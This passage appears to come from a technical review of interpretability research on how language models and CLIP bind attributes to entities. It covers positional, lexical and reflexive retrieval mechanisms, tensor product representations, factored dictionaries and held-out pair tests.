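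Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that differed only in position encoding and attention span. Removing the position encoding from the layers that attend to the whole text cut positional answers from 19.4% to 10.0% and raised lexical ones from 46.6% to 68.6%. Restricting half of the layers to nearby tokens without removing any position encoding didn't produce this shift. The choice of encoding therefore seems to be a cause of the difference, rather than just happening to vary between model families.

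### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one formula. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score for the answer from group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

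The first term is a bell curve centered on the positional group, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds a fixed amount to a single group. The researchers ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, averaged the model's answer probabilities for each combination, and fitted the weights on 70% of these averages.

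The table shows how well versions of the formula predicted held-out averages for Gemma 2 2B in a task about musicians, genres and instruments. The measure is Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap.

| Version | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
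| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper emphasises the gap between 0.95 for the full formula and 0.44 for the earlier view that models retrieve by position alone. That comparison is harsh on the earlier view, because the exact positional version puts all its probability on one group and has no fitted weights, so it does worse than a uniform guess. The lexical and reflexive terms together still add a substantial 0.12 to 0.26 over the bell-curve version, which is a fairer baseline. The full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on the same task in Qwen2.5-7B and on a second task in both models.

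The experiments deliberately made the mechanisms point to different answers, whereas in an ordinary prompt all three point to the right one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism and the other relevant mechanism point to the same answer, the model consistently gave that answer. So the weights describe which mechanism prevails when they point to different answers, and retrieval can be reliable when several mechanisms point to the same answer, even if each one alone is unreliable.

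### Is the lexical route a composite code?

The lexical signal at the last token can't specify the pair of Ann and ale, because the question "What does Ann love?" doesn't contain "ale". This matters because the lexical mechanism looks more like a return to composite latents than the other two do, since it seems to need something that stands for Ann and ale together. The intervention confirms that the signal doesn't specify the pair, because the copied signal came from a prompt where Ann loved pie, yet it retrieved ale. A signal for Ann and pie together would have found no match in the original prompt. In another experiment, Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the queried word from attending to any of the entities in the list, and accuracy in a task that relies on the lexical mechanism stayed at 90%. The model can apparently build the lexical signal from the word in the question alone.

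The token "ale" does have to carry something about Ann, but a sum is enough. If an attention head copies the name into the token through a matrix $M$, the activation there is roughly

$$f(\text{ale}) + M f(\text{Ann}).$$

This is the matrix binding described by Wattenberg and Viégas, and the small transformer in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* builds its addresses in a similar way. A latent for $Mf(\text{Ann})$ would mean "the item here belongs to Ann". This role-specific latent is a composite in the weak sense that it combines a name with a role, but it can be reused for ale, pie or anything else Ann might love. With the 47 names and 20 cities in the grid study's word lists, the lexical route would need 47 such latents, while a latent for every name-city pair would require 940.

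Direct evidence about this code comes from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. To isolate one reason for a high dot product between an attention head's query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, they computed

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^{\top} \mid \text{no match}],$$

where the two averages differ only in whether the key matches the query on the feature of interest. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives the directions that the head uses for that feature, and the number of large singular values gives their dimension.

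Their prompts placed nine objects in nine lettered boxes and asked which box held one of them. To isolate the lexical feature, they replaced the queried object with another and kept its box and list position the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, the order feature usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions and the lexical feature 9 or 10, and neither number seemed to depend on how many objects the prompts contained. Swapping either the order part or the lexical part of the keys between two boxes moved some of the attention from one box to the other. Swapping both parts moved most of it, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

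In the lexical subspace, the vectors clustered by object. A code with an unrelated direction for every combination of object and box would look different, so these results favour reusable parts. They don't show how a model answers a question that gives two clues from the same group, such as "What music did Mary play on the guitar?" The model could search for a joint Mary-and-guitar signal, but adding separate matches for Mary and the guitar would work just as well, and none of these experiments distinguishes the two.

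### What a dictionary would have to contain

If the grid is close to additive, it needs far fewer latents. With 47 names, four relations and 20 cities, a latent for every possible fact would require 3,760. Separate latents for the 20 cities, three entity indices and four relation indices total 27 at the attribute tokens. Adding the copied names for the lexical route makes 74. The reflexive route also needs pointers, but again one for each possible answer rather than one for each pair.

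A dictionary with only contents and positions would leave out the last two groups. This would hardly matter in a prompt with two pairs, which may be why swapping identifiers reversed the answers almost every time in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments. In the middle of a long list, or in a model such as Gemma 4, swapping only the position components of two items would often leave the answer unchanged, because the copied name would still point to the original item. That result could easily be mistaken for proof that the position component plays no part in binding.

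None of these studies found its components with an unsupervised dictionary. Lee and colleagues' method requires the researcher to choose the feature in advance, and they expect that working without labels will be difficult because the components have different dimensions. A flat dictionary trained on ordinary text might well find some of the copied names, since each recurs with many different items. But each arbitrary pair, such as Ann and ale, is so rare that the dictionary would gain little from a latent for it. If the dictionary did learn a latent for a name together with an item, it would probably be because the two often occur together in the training text, and we would learn little from it about how the model looks up a pair it has just read.

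## Dictionaries factored into fillers and roles

Latents such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object" can distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor", even when a single activation holds the whole sentence. However, a flat dictionary has to learn each of these latents separately. A factored dictionary would store each word (the filler) and each place in the sentence (the role) once, and calculate the vector for a pair from the two.

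The best-known formula for combining fillers with roles is the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in the late 1980s to show how a neural network could represent symbolic structures. It is an example of what Wattenberg and Viégas call tensor binding.

### Outer products and unbinding

Every filler has a vector $f$ and every role has a vector $r$. A structure is the sum of the outer products of its pairs:

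$$E = \sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}$$

Take the two scenes with coloured shapes, and let the colours be fillers and the shapes roles. Suppose red is $(2,1)$, blue is $(1,2)$, square is $(1,0)$ and circle is $(1,1)$. The red square and blue circle then give

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix},$$

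while the blue square and red circle give

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices differ, so the pairing survives the addition.

Unbinding recovers the filler of a given role. It uses a dual vector $u_j$ for each role, chosen so that $r_j \cdot u_j = 1$ and $r_i \cdot u_j = 0$ for every other role. Multiplying by it removes all the other pairs:

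$$E u_j = \sum_i f_i\,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j$$

The dual vector for square is $(1,-1)$, and multiplying the first matrix by it gives $(3-1,\,3-2) = (2,1)$, which is red. The dual vector for circle is $(0,1)$, which gives $(1,2)$, or blue. Multiplying by the role vector for square instead gives $(3,3)$, the sum of red and blue, because the two role vectors are not orthogonal. Dual vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as roles.

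A network's activations are vectors of a fixed length, so studies of real networks flatten the matrix and add a linear map:

$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}(E) + b$$

This makes the hypothesis much broader. For any one role, $W\,\mathrm{vec}(f r^{\top})$ is a matrix times $f$, with a different matrix for each role, so the formula includes matrix binding. It even includes a sum of content and identifier. If every filler and role vector has an extra coordinate fixed at 1, the outer product contains $f$ and $r$ on their own, and $W$ can select these and ignore the products. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a network multiplies fillers by roles.

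### Recurrent networks as a first test

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and compress it into a single vector, so they have to solve the binding problem for pooled vectors. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) trained such networks to encode sequences of up to six digits into a vector and then reproduce the digits from it. They fitted the formula above to these vectors, learning the filler vectors, the role vectors and the linear map. Then they gave the fitted vectors to the network's own decoder and measured how often it still produced the right sequence, which they call the substitution accuracy.

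The researchers had to specify the roles in advance. Substitution accuracy was 87% with roles that count positions from the left, 11% with roles that count from the right, and over 99% with roles that combine both counts. Only roles for positions in a tree fitted a network that processes digits along that tree. None of the six role schemes worked well for a network that reads in both directions, although that network itself reproduced only 83% of sequences correctly.

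A "bag of words" that gives every word the same role did nearly as well as structured roles in most tests on four sentence encoders of the time. So these encoders seemed to contain little information about which word filled which role.

### Deriving a sparse autoencoder

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that tensor products explain why several interpretability methods work. They fit a formula, which they call a Tensor Product Encoder, that predicts an activation from the list of filler–role pairs in the input. The encoder does not take the activation itself as input.

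They first fitted it to six recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. Substitution accuracy averaged 99.97%, and $R^2$ averaged 0.94. One reversing network had an $R^2$ of only 0.83 but a substitution accuracy of 100%, so the variance the encoder missed did not affect the decoder's output.

Their other data were sentences such as "the chef will help the linguist", made from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. $R^2$ was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, and between 0.64 and 0.74 for three language models at the final full stop. Zhang and McCoy suggest that training doesn't specifically push a language model to summarise the sentence at the full stop. But the activation there depends only on the three words that vary, so whatever the sum of three pair vectors leaves unexplained must come from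 interactions between those words, unless the encoder's training fell short of the best fit.

To derive a sparse autoencoder, they run the formula backwards. Let $W^{+}$ be the pseudoinverse of $W$, the matrix that comes closest to undoing it. Then $W^{+}(h-b)$ approximately recovers $E$. Multiplying by $u_j$ extracts the filler in role $j$, and a dot product with a candidate filler $f_\star$ measures how well it matches. Every step is linear, so they combine into one set of encoder weights:

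$$s(h) = f_\star^{\top} E\, u_j \approx (u_j \otimes f_\star)^{\top} W^{+}(h - b)$$

Setting negative values to zero turns this score into the strength of a latent for "$f_\star$ in role $j$". In the numerical example, the latent for a red square would have strength $2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$ in the first scene. The latent for a blue square would have strength 4, although that scene contains no blue square. A latent stays off for absent pairs only if the filler vectors overlap very little.

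With one latent for each filler-role pair, the sentences need 77 latents for subjects, 77 for objects and 5 for verbs. The calculation therefore yields a flat dictionary of 159 role-specific latents, and the factoring appears only in how the weights are related.

Zhang and McCoy compared this dictionary with TopK autoencoders trained without labels and with autoencoders trained to match each latent to a labelled pair. They measured quality as the probability that a latent activates more strongly on a random sentence with its pair than on one without it, so guessing scores 50%.

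| Model | TopK: $R^2$, quality | Trained with labels: $R^2$, quality | Calculated: $R^2$, quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 0.980, 72.5% | 0.968, 100.0% | 0.929, 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 0.989, 92.6% | 0.987, 97.3% | 0.968, 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979, 80.8% | 0.965, 99.4% | 0.916, 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971, 94.1% | 0.998, 99.8% | 0.993, 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.984, 94.0% | 0.989, 99.9% | 0.982, 99.3% |
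| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990, 97.9% | 0.991, 99.5% | 0.985, 99.9% |

The calculated dictionaries do about as well as those trained with labels. This is the fair comparison, because the Tensor Product Encoder was also trained on the labelled words. The calculated dictionaries score higher on quality than the TopK dictionaries for every model, but the TopK dictionaries were trained without being given the pairs.

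Neither measure gives much evidence about binding. For Qwen3-8B, the calculated dictionary has an $R^2$ of 0.99, while the Tensor Product Encoder behind it has 0.71. The dictionary scores higher because it takes the actual activation as input and can adjust 159 strengths, so its score mainly shows that the activations vary within the space those 159 directions span. Zhang and McCoy don't report how many of these latents are active at once, so the calculated dictionary may not be sparse.

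The quality score hardly depends on roles. A latent that responds to "actor" anywhere in the sentence would score about 99.4% as a detector of "actor as subject". It goes wrong only on sentences where the actor is the object, about 1 in 77 of those without an actor as subject. A dictionary of nouns with no role information could therefore match most of the scores above.

### Patching with calculated differences

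A causal test is more relevant, and Zhang and McCoy ran one on three language models. One prompt says that the linguist will see the student and continues "the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". A second prompt has an actor in place of the linguist. They first patched single activations from one run into the other and measured how far the answer changed. In the calculated version, they predicted the copied activation by adding the difference between two pairs,

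$$W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}})\, r_{\text{subject}}^{\top}\big).$$

Across all layers and 14 token positions, the two sets of results had correlations of 0.9998 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.99999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.99991 for GPT-OSS-20B. The mean absolute differences in the effect were about 0.001 or less. Adding the difference changes the model's behaviour almost exactly as the real activation does, even though the Tensor Product Encoder leaves much of the variance unexplained. Most of that variance is presumably common to the two prompts and cancels out.

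A flat dictionary could make exactly the same edit by subtracting its "actor as subject" direction and adding "linguist as subject". It would also explain the additive analogies that Zhang and McCoy derive, such as

$$\langle 2\;1\;7\rangle - \langle 3\;1\;0\rangle + \langle 3\;5\;0\rangle \approx \langle 2\;5\;7\rangle,$$

where each bracket is the encoding of a sequence. "1 in second place" cancels, and so do "3 in first place" and "0 in third place", whatever the vectors for these pairs are. The derivations of probes and sparse autoencoders also need only a sum of pair vectors. What the tensor product adds is that a word's vectors in different roles are related to each other, and neither the patching nor the analogies test this.

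### When factoring adds nothing

The encoders in these experiments didn't have to relate the dictionary's vectors to one another. In the patching study, filler vectors had 128 dimensions and role vectors had 4, for 82 words and 3 roles, so each word and each role can have its own coordinate. The outer product for a word-role pair is then a matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The 1 selects one column of $W$, which training can set to any vector. A Tensor Product Encoder of this size can therefore reproduce any flat role-specific dictionary, including one where the vectors for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" are unrelated.

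The factored dictionary is also larger than a flat one. $W$ has $128 \times 4 = 512$ columns in the patching study and twice as many in the language-model encoders used for the table above, while a flat dictionary needs only 159 vectors. Zhang and McCoy deliberately chose more role dimensions than roles because exact unbinding requires it. A real constraint would have to come from the fillers. For example, if 77 nouns shared 20 dimensions, their vectors in each role would be linear transformations of the same 20-dimensional arrangement.

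McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, acknowledge and demonstrate that a tensor product can closely fit an encoder that has no factored structure. They built an encoder that gives every pair of letter and position its own random vector and adds the vectors up, then trained a decoder to copy sequences from the sum. A fitted tensor product worked well as a substitute for this encoder on pairs used in the fitting, but failed completely on pairs left out of it.

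A milder form of the problem appears in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello. Linear probes can read the state of the board from its activations using 192 directions, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three states (empty, the current player's or the opponent's). Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a factored probe instead. It maps the activation to a matrix $B$ and scores square $s$ and state $c$ as $r_s^{\top} B f_c$.

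When the square vectors had 64 dimensions, as many as there are squares, the directions implied by the factored probe matched the separately trained linear probes almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues call this version a "simple reparameterization" of the linear probes. With 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for states, the factored probe still reached about 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the parameters.

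Most of that saving is possible without shared structure. The probe's prediction stays the same if all three scores for a square rise by the same amount, so any probe needs only two directions per square, or 128 in total. The factored probe uses $52 \times 2 = 104$, a further saving of less than a fifth. Lee and colleagues also edited the board state inside the model and checked which moves it then treated as legal. Edits based on either kind of probe left almost no errors. This confirms that the model uses the board state, but it doesn't favour the factored description. However, the square vectors form a curved surface that follows the board's rows and columns, which a plain list of 192 directions wouldn't show.

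### Pairs left out of training

Held-out pairs can distinguish the two descriptions, because only a factored dictionary can calculate a vector for a pair absent from its training data. Zhang and McCoy ran such a test on their recurrent networks. They excluded one token at each of the six positions from the Tensor Product Encoder's training data, for example token 2 in first place and token 7 in second place, although the networks had been trained on every pair. They then tested on 5,000 sequences with at least one held-out pair.

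| Task and network | Substitution accuracy, familiar pairs | Substitution accuracy, new pairs | $R^2$, familiar pairs | $R^2$, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, simple recurrent | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Copy, LSTM | 100.0% | 96.3% | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Copy, GRU | 99.9% | 82.3% | 0.960 | 0.901 |
| Reverse, simple recurrent | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.834 | 0.824 |
| Reverse, LSTM | 99.9% | 94.6% | 0.989 | 0.976 |
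| Reverse, GRU | 100.0% | 91.0% | 0.950 | 0.900 |

LSTMs and GRUs are recurrent networks with gates that control what information they retain. Zhang and McCoy write that both stay above 90%, but the copying GRU scores 82.3%. The six networks average 94.0%.

That accuracy needs a baseline because, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues point out, a process of elimination can also produce high accuracy. If five of six tokens are in the right place and the sixth is known to be somewhere in the sequence, only one place remains for it. With $n$ new pairs, such a guess is right $1/n!$ of the time. If Zhang and McCoy's test sequences were otherwise random, about 88% of them contain only one new pair, and elimination could reach about 93%. The simple recurrent networks clearly beat this baseline, the LSTMs beat it by one to three points and the GRUs fall short of it. The baseline is generous, since the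 artificial encoder with random pair vectors did far worse. Even so, only the simple recurrent networks give strong evidence of a shared rule.

For sentences, Zhang and McCoy held out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. They report only $R^2$, and only for the embedding models.

| Embedding model | $R^2$, familiar pairs | $R^2$, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.968 | 0.959 |
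| EmbeddingGemma | 0.988 | 0.960 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.962 | 0.935 |

The drop is small, and it would be much larger if each noun had unrelated vectors as subject and object. But a good prediction doesn't require binding. If an embedding mostly records that "professor", "see" and "chef" are present, an encoder trained on "professor" as an object can predict its contribution as a subject by reusing the same vector. A comparison with a bag of words would have shown how much the roles contribute. Another useful check would be whether the predicted vector is closer to the embedding of the correct sentence than to that of the sentence with subject and object swapped.

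### New pairs at a language model's full stop

The clearest evidence for factoring comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues' tests on seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. They studied the full stop after lists of five nouns and after sentences with two clauses. Because the full stop comes last, its activation can pool information about everything before it. To check that it does, they trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the text from this activation alone. They then replaced the activation with a fitted tensor product and checked whether the reconstruction was still correct word for word, which, unlike $R^2$, requires every noun to be in the right position.

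They withheld ten nouns from each position and added a penalty that discourages the encoder from using more dimensions than it needs. For the filler vectors, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_k \sqrt{\sum_i f_{ik}^2},$$

where $f_{ik}$ is coordinate $k$ of filler $i$, and the role vectors have a matching term. It pushes whole coordinates to zero, which leaves less room for a separate vector for each pair.

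On examples with five new pairs, the penalty raised accuracy from 0% to 86% for Gemma, 90% for Llama 3.1 and 86% for OLMo 2, the three models where the researchers tuned its strength. Elimination would succeed less than 1% of the time. These accuracies were measured on the pairs used to choose $\lambda$, but the encoders also did substantially better than elimination on a separate set of pairs, in all seven models and at every layer tested except some first layers.

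These results are evidence against a dictionary of unrelated pair vectors, at least as a description of the full stop. They also suggest that the identifiability problem arises in practice, because training without a penalty apparently produced vectors that did not generalize to any new pairs. Zhang and McCoy trained their encoders on reconstruction error alone and ran no held-out test on language models, so the encoders behind their patching results may amount to flat dictionaries.

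The held-out pairs were new only to the Tensor Product Encoder, so the test shows that the model's existing vectors follow a shared rule, but not that the model would build the right vector for a pair absent from its own training. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that neural networks often handle familiar words in new positions badly. A network might learn each pair's vector from training on that pair and still arrange the vectors regularly.

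### Replacing and editing a model's own activations

A separate transformer reconstructed the text, so the full-stop experiments don't show that the language models themselves use this structure. To test whether a model does, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They replaced its activations with tensor products at every layer and at every input token that varied between examples. In the most successful version, each token's activation contains a filler-role pair for that token and one for every earlier token. Each role describes both the filler's place in the input and the place where it is represented. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the activation at "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as represented at the verb". Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, with the largest drop in arithmetic.

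They also edited individual pairs. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. The model then answered as if the economists were polite. Moving adjectives this way worked 98% of the time in a task that changes a sentence's tense, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%, which is good causal evidence that the model uses these vectors.

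One control tested whether such edits simply change a word's position in the sequence. The researchers chose pairs of sentences in which an adjective moves from the fifth word to the eighth, but between different grammatical positions in each sentence. If only sequence position mattered, the edit calculated for one sentence would also work in the other. Accuracy dropped substantially when they swapped the edits, so the roles carry grammatical information.

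Editing only a word's own token worked almost as well as editing every token when the researchers changed which word filled a role, but much less well when they moved a word to a new role. So GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at its own token but to spread information about structure over several tokens.

This makes the held-out tests on GPT-OSS harder to interpret. The tensor products did substantially better than elimination on every task except arithmetic, where accuracy in the tuning runs was 43% with two new pairs, below the 50% that elimination would give. But each tensor product replaces an activation at its original token. A vector for the word alone, placed at the right token, might already preserve much of the order, so part of the binding could come from the token's position. The full stop is a better test because everything has to be stored at that one token.

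### Learning the roles

In all the experiments so far, people specified the roles. The role scheme for GPT-OSS on code contained 3,771 roles. A good fit also doesn't identify the roles that a network uses. If a network tracks position only from the left, roles defined by position from both ends will fit it just as well, because the encoder can ignore the position from the right.

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues developed ROLE, a method that learns the roles, in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019). They applied it to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, an artificial task of translating commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" becomes two left turns and a jump. The network got 98.5% of test commands right, but nobody knew which roles its encoding used. ROLE adds a second recurrent network that reads the command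 and gives each word a weighted mixture of 50 learned role vectors. A penalty pushes this network to put nearly all of each word's weight on one role.

ROLE reached a substitution accuracy of 94.8%. The best hand-made scheme, which defines a word's role by its neighbours, reached 44.0%, and the others were all below 11%.

A weighted mixture can carry more information than a choice among 50 roles, so Soulos and colleagues also made each word use only its strongest role. Accuracy fell to 81.7%, but it recovered to 92.4% when they trained a new encoder on these fixed roles. Most of the result therefore holds with discrete roles. They also wrote rules that predict each word's role, and the rules worked equally well on commands they hadn't used to write them.

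Learned roles have their own identifiability problem, because the network that assigns them receives the command as input and may do some of the grammatical analysis itself. High accuracy shows that some assignment of roles makes the encoding additive, but not that the original network computes those roles.

ROLE also still needs the input text, because it takes the fillers from the words of the command. A sparse autoencoder has only the activation. To replace a sparse autoencoder, a factored dictionary would have to infer both fillers and roles from the activation, and its decoder would have to multiply them, as polynomial decoders do. Such a dictionary could be much smaller. The lists that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues used draw on 300 nouns, so five positions would require 1,500 role-specific latents but only 300 fillers and 5 roles.

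## Additive objects and multiplicative binding in image and text embeddings

CLIP is the most studied of the models that have to represent binding in one pooled vector. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and training on 400 million captioned images moved the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. To find the caption for a picture, a user compares the picture's vector with those of the captions by cosine similarity.

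### Information that CLIP has but does not match

CLIP is poor at distinguishing which attribute belongs to which object when matching images to captions. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, using images with two captions each, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". The correct caption had the higher similarity 56% of the time on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with coloured shapes, and 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE, which shows coloured animals.

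By contrast, linear probes trained to name the colour of the cube, the sphere or the cylinder were right for 96% of CLEVR images and 100% of captions. A fair baseline is a probe that can tell which colours are present but has to guess which object has which colour. It would score about 56%, compared with 12% for random guessing among the eight colours. Both encoders therefore clearly represent which colour belongs to which object.

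Koishigarina and colleagues then left CLIP unchanged and trained a single matrix to multiply the text vectors before comparing them with the image vectors. On test scenes, this raised the share of correct matches from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. They conclude that both encoders represent binding and are merely misaligned.

However, the test scenes contained new pairs of objects, and each object had already appeared in training. CLEVR has 24 kinds of object (three shapes in eight colours) and PUG:SPARE has 96, while the vectors have 768 dimensions. If every object has its own vector in each encoder, a matrix of this size can match each object's vector in one encoder to its vector in the other. The repair would then work without any rule for combining colours with shapes.

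### Two kinds of recognition

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis and colleagues look for such a rule. Their definition of binding has two parts, concept recognition and object recognition. Let $\text{sim}(s, y)$ be the cosine similarity between the vectors for a scene $s$ and a query $y$. A model has concept recognition if, for every scene and every type of concept,

$$\min_{v \text{ present}} \text{sim}(s, v) > \max_{v' \text{ absent}} \text{sim}(s, v').$$

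Object recognition is the same condition for whole objects, so a red square and a blue circle must both score higher than a red circle or a blue square.

A binding function maps a scene's contents to its vector. CLIP has two, one for images and one for text. Uselis and colleagues argue that the two are more likely to agree on unfamiliar objects if both follow the same simple rule. If each encoder has instead learned its objects case by case, nothing ensures that the two will agree on a new one.

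### Scenes as sums of objects

To see how CLIP represents a scene, they estimated a vector $u_o$ for each object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it. They then tested the formula

$$f(x_s) \approx u_{o_1} + u_{o_2},$$

where $f(x_s)$ is the embedding of a scene with two objects. For captions built from 400 possible objects, the formula explained 90% of the variance, or 92% when each object had separate vectors for first and second place. For CLIP's image embeddings of PUG:SPARE, the figures were 75% and 84%. An untrained text encoder reached 47% and 69%, so training made the embeddings more additive.

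Most of this fit doesn't depend on binding. A sum of concept vectors, which doesn't record which color goes with which shape, already explained 83% to 84% of the variance in text embeddings. The information that distinguishes a red square and a blue circle from a red circle and a blue square must be in the remaining 16% to 17%, and object vectors explain only 7 or 8 percentage points of that.

The object vectors can also edit scene embeddings. Uselis and colleagues subtracted one object's vector from a scene's embedding, added the vector of an object that differed in one concept, and looked for the real scene with the most similar embedding. With CLIP's embeddings of CLEVR images, they found the intended scene essentially every time when the two original objects had no concept in common. Vectors from pictures of single objects worked 97% of the time.

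When the objects shared a concept, such as a red cube and a red sphere, success fell to 38%, and to 8% with vectors from single objects. Adding the two objects' vectors includes red twice. If CLIP's embedding includes red only about once, subtracting the whole red cube removes too much, which would explain why weaker edits often worked better. The additive formula is therefore least accurate for scenes whose objects share features, where binding errors are also most common.

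### What remains without the concepts

Uselis and colleagues also subtracted either the concept vectors or the object vectors from each scene and trained new linear probes on what was left. The table shows how often these probes met the conditions for concept and object recognition.

| Encoder and subtraction | Text, concepts | Text, objects | Images, concepts | Images, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
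| CLIP, nothing | 100% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| CLIP, concept vectors | 6% | 99% | 5% | 85% |
| CLIP, object vectors | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Untrained, nothing | 94% | 60% | 76% | 71% |
| Untrained, concept vectors | 2% | 26% | 6% | 66% |
| Untrained, object vectors | 1% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

The near-zero scores are almost inevitable because an object's vector is an average over the scenes that contain it. After the subtraction, scenes with and without the object have almost the same average, so a linear probe has almost nothing to learn from. The same is true of concepts, and the scores also collapse for untrained encoders.

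Objects in text can still be identified with 99% accuracy after the concepts are removed. This is surprising because anyone who can identify a red square can also say that it is red. The leftover vectors for red square, red circle and the other red objects average out to roughly zero, so no single direction picks out red things in general, although each combination still has its own direction.

CLIP's vector for a red square includes a term specific to that pairing, separate from the terms for "red" and "square". A dictionary with latents only for colours and shapes would leave this term in its reconstruction error, while one with a latent for each combination could represent it. This favours composite latents as a description of CLIP, unless these pairing terms can be calculated from the individual concepts by some rule.

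Almost any network that processes colour and shape together nonlinearly will produce some terms specific to their combinations, so the presence of these terms in CLIP doesn't show that it learned them for binding. Even in the untrained image encoder, objects were recognisable 66% of the time without the concept vectors.

In the experiment's other control, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the vectors of the wrong objects and found that CLIP's accuracy stayed high. This control is less useful than it looks because they always subtracted the same wrong vector for a given object, which amounts to giving that object a new label. In the untrained text encoder, the control raised object accuracy from 60% to 93%.

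### Predicting objects that were left out

To test whether CLIP has a rule for combining concepts, Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its concepts. The training data covered between 10% and 90% of the possible objects, and the test scenes contained only the remaining objects. The researchers then checked whether linear probes trained on real embeddings could recognise the concepts and objects in the predicted ones.

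| Encoder | Concepts recognised | Held-out objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 97% | 17% |
| DINOv2, images | 100% | 10% |
| CLIP, text | 100% | 21% |

These are the best scores across many network sizes and training settings, which makes the failure on objects more convincing. Someone who knew the concepts in a scene and guessed the pairing would be right about half the time. Two methods based on decision trees did no better than the networks.

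The experiment can't prove that CLIP has no rule, because complexity here means difficulty for the approximators the researchers tried. The small number of objects may also contribute to the problem, since 24 combinations give a network few examples. That explanation is weaker for the captions, which had 400.

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar result with a different approach in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*. They kept CLIP's image embeddings fixed and trained several formulas to combine the word vectors of a phrase such as "red cube" into one vector that matches the image embedding. They tested the formulas on colour-shape combinations left out of training, with five answers to choose from.

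For pictures of a single object, adding the word vectors gave the right answer 85% of the time, and a formula with fillers and roles did so 81% of the time. Multiplying the word vectors coordinate by coordinate scored 5%, below the 20% expected from guessing. When the picture had two objects and the wrong answers swapped their colours, no method did better than chance. Multiplication evidently doesn't help when the image embeddings don't follow a matching rule.

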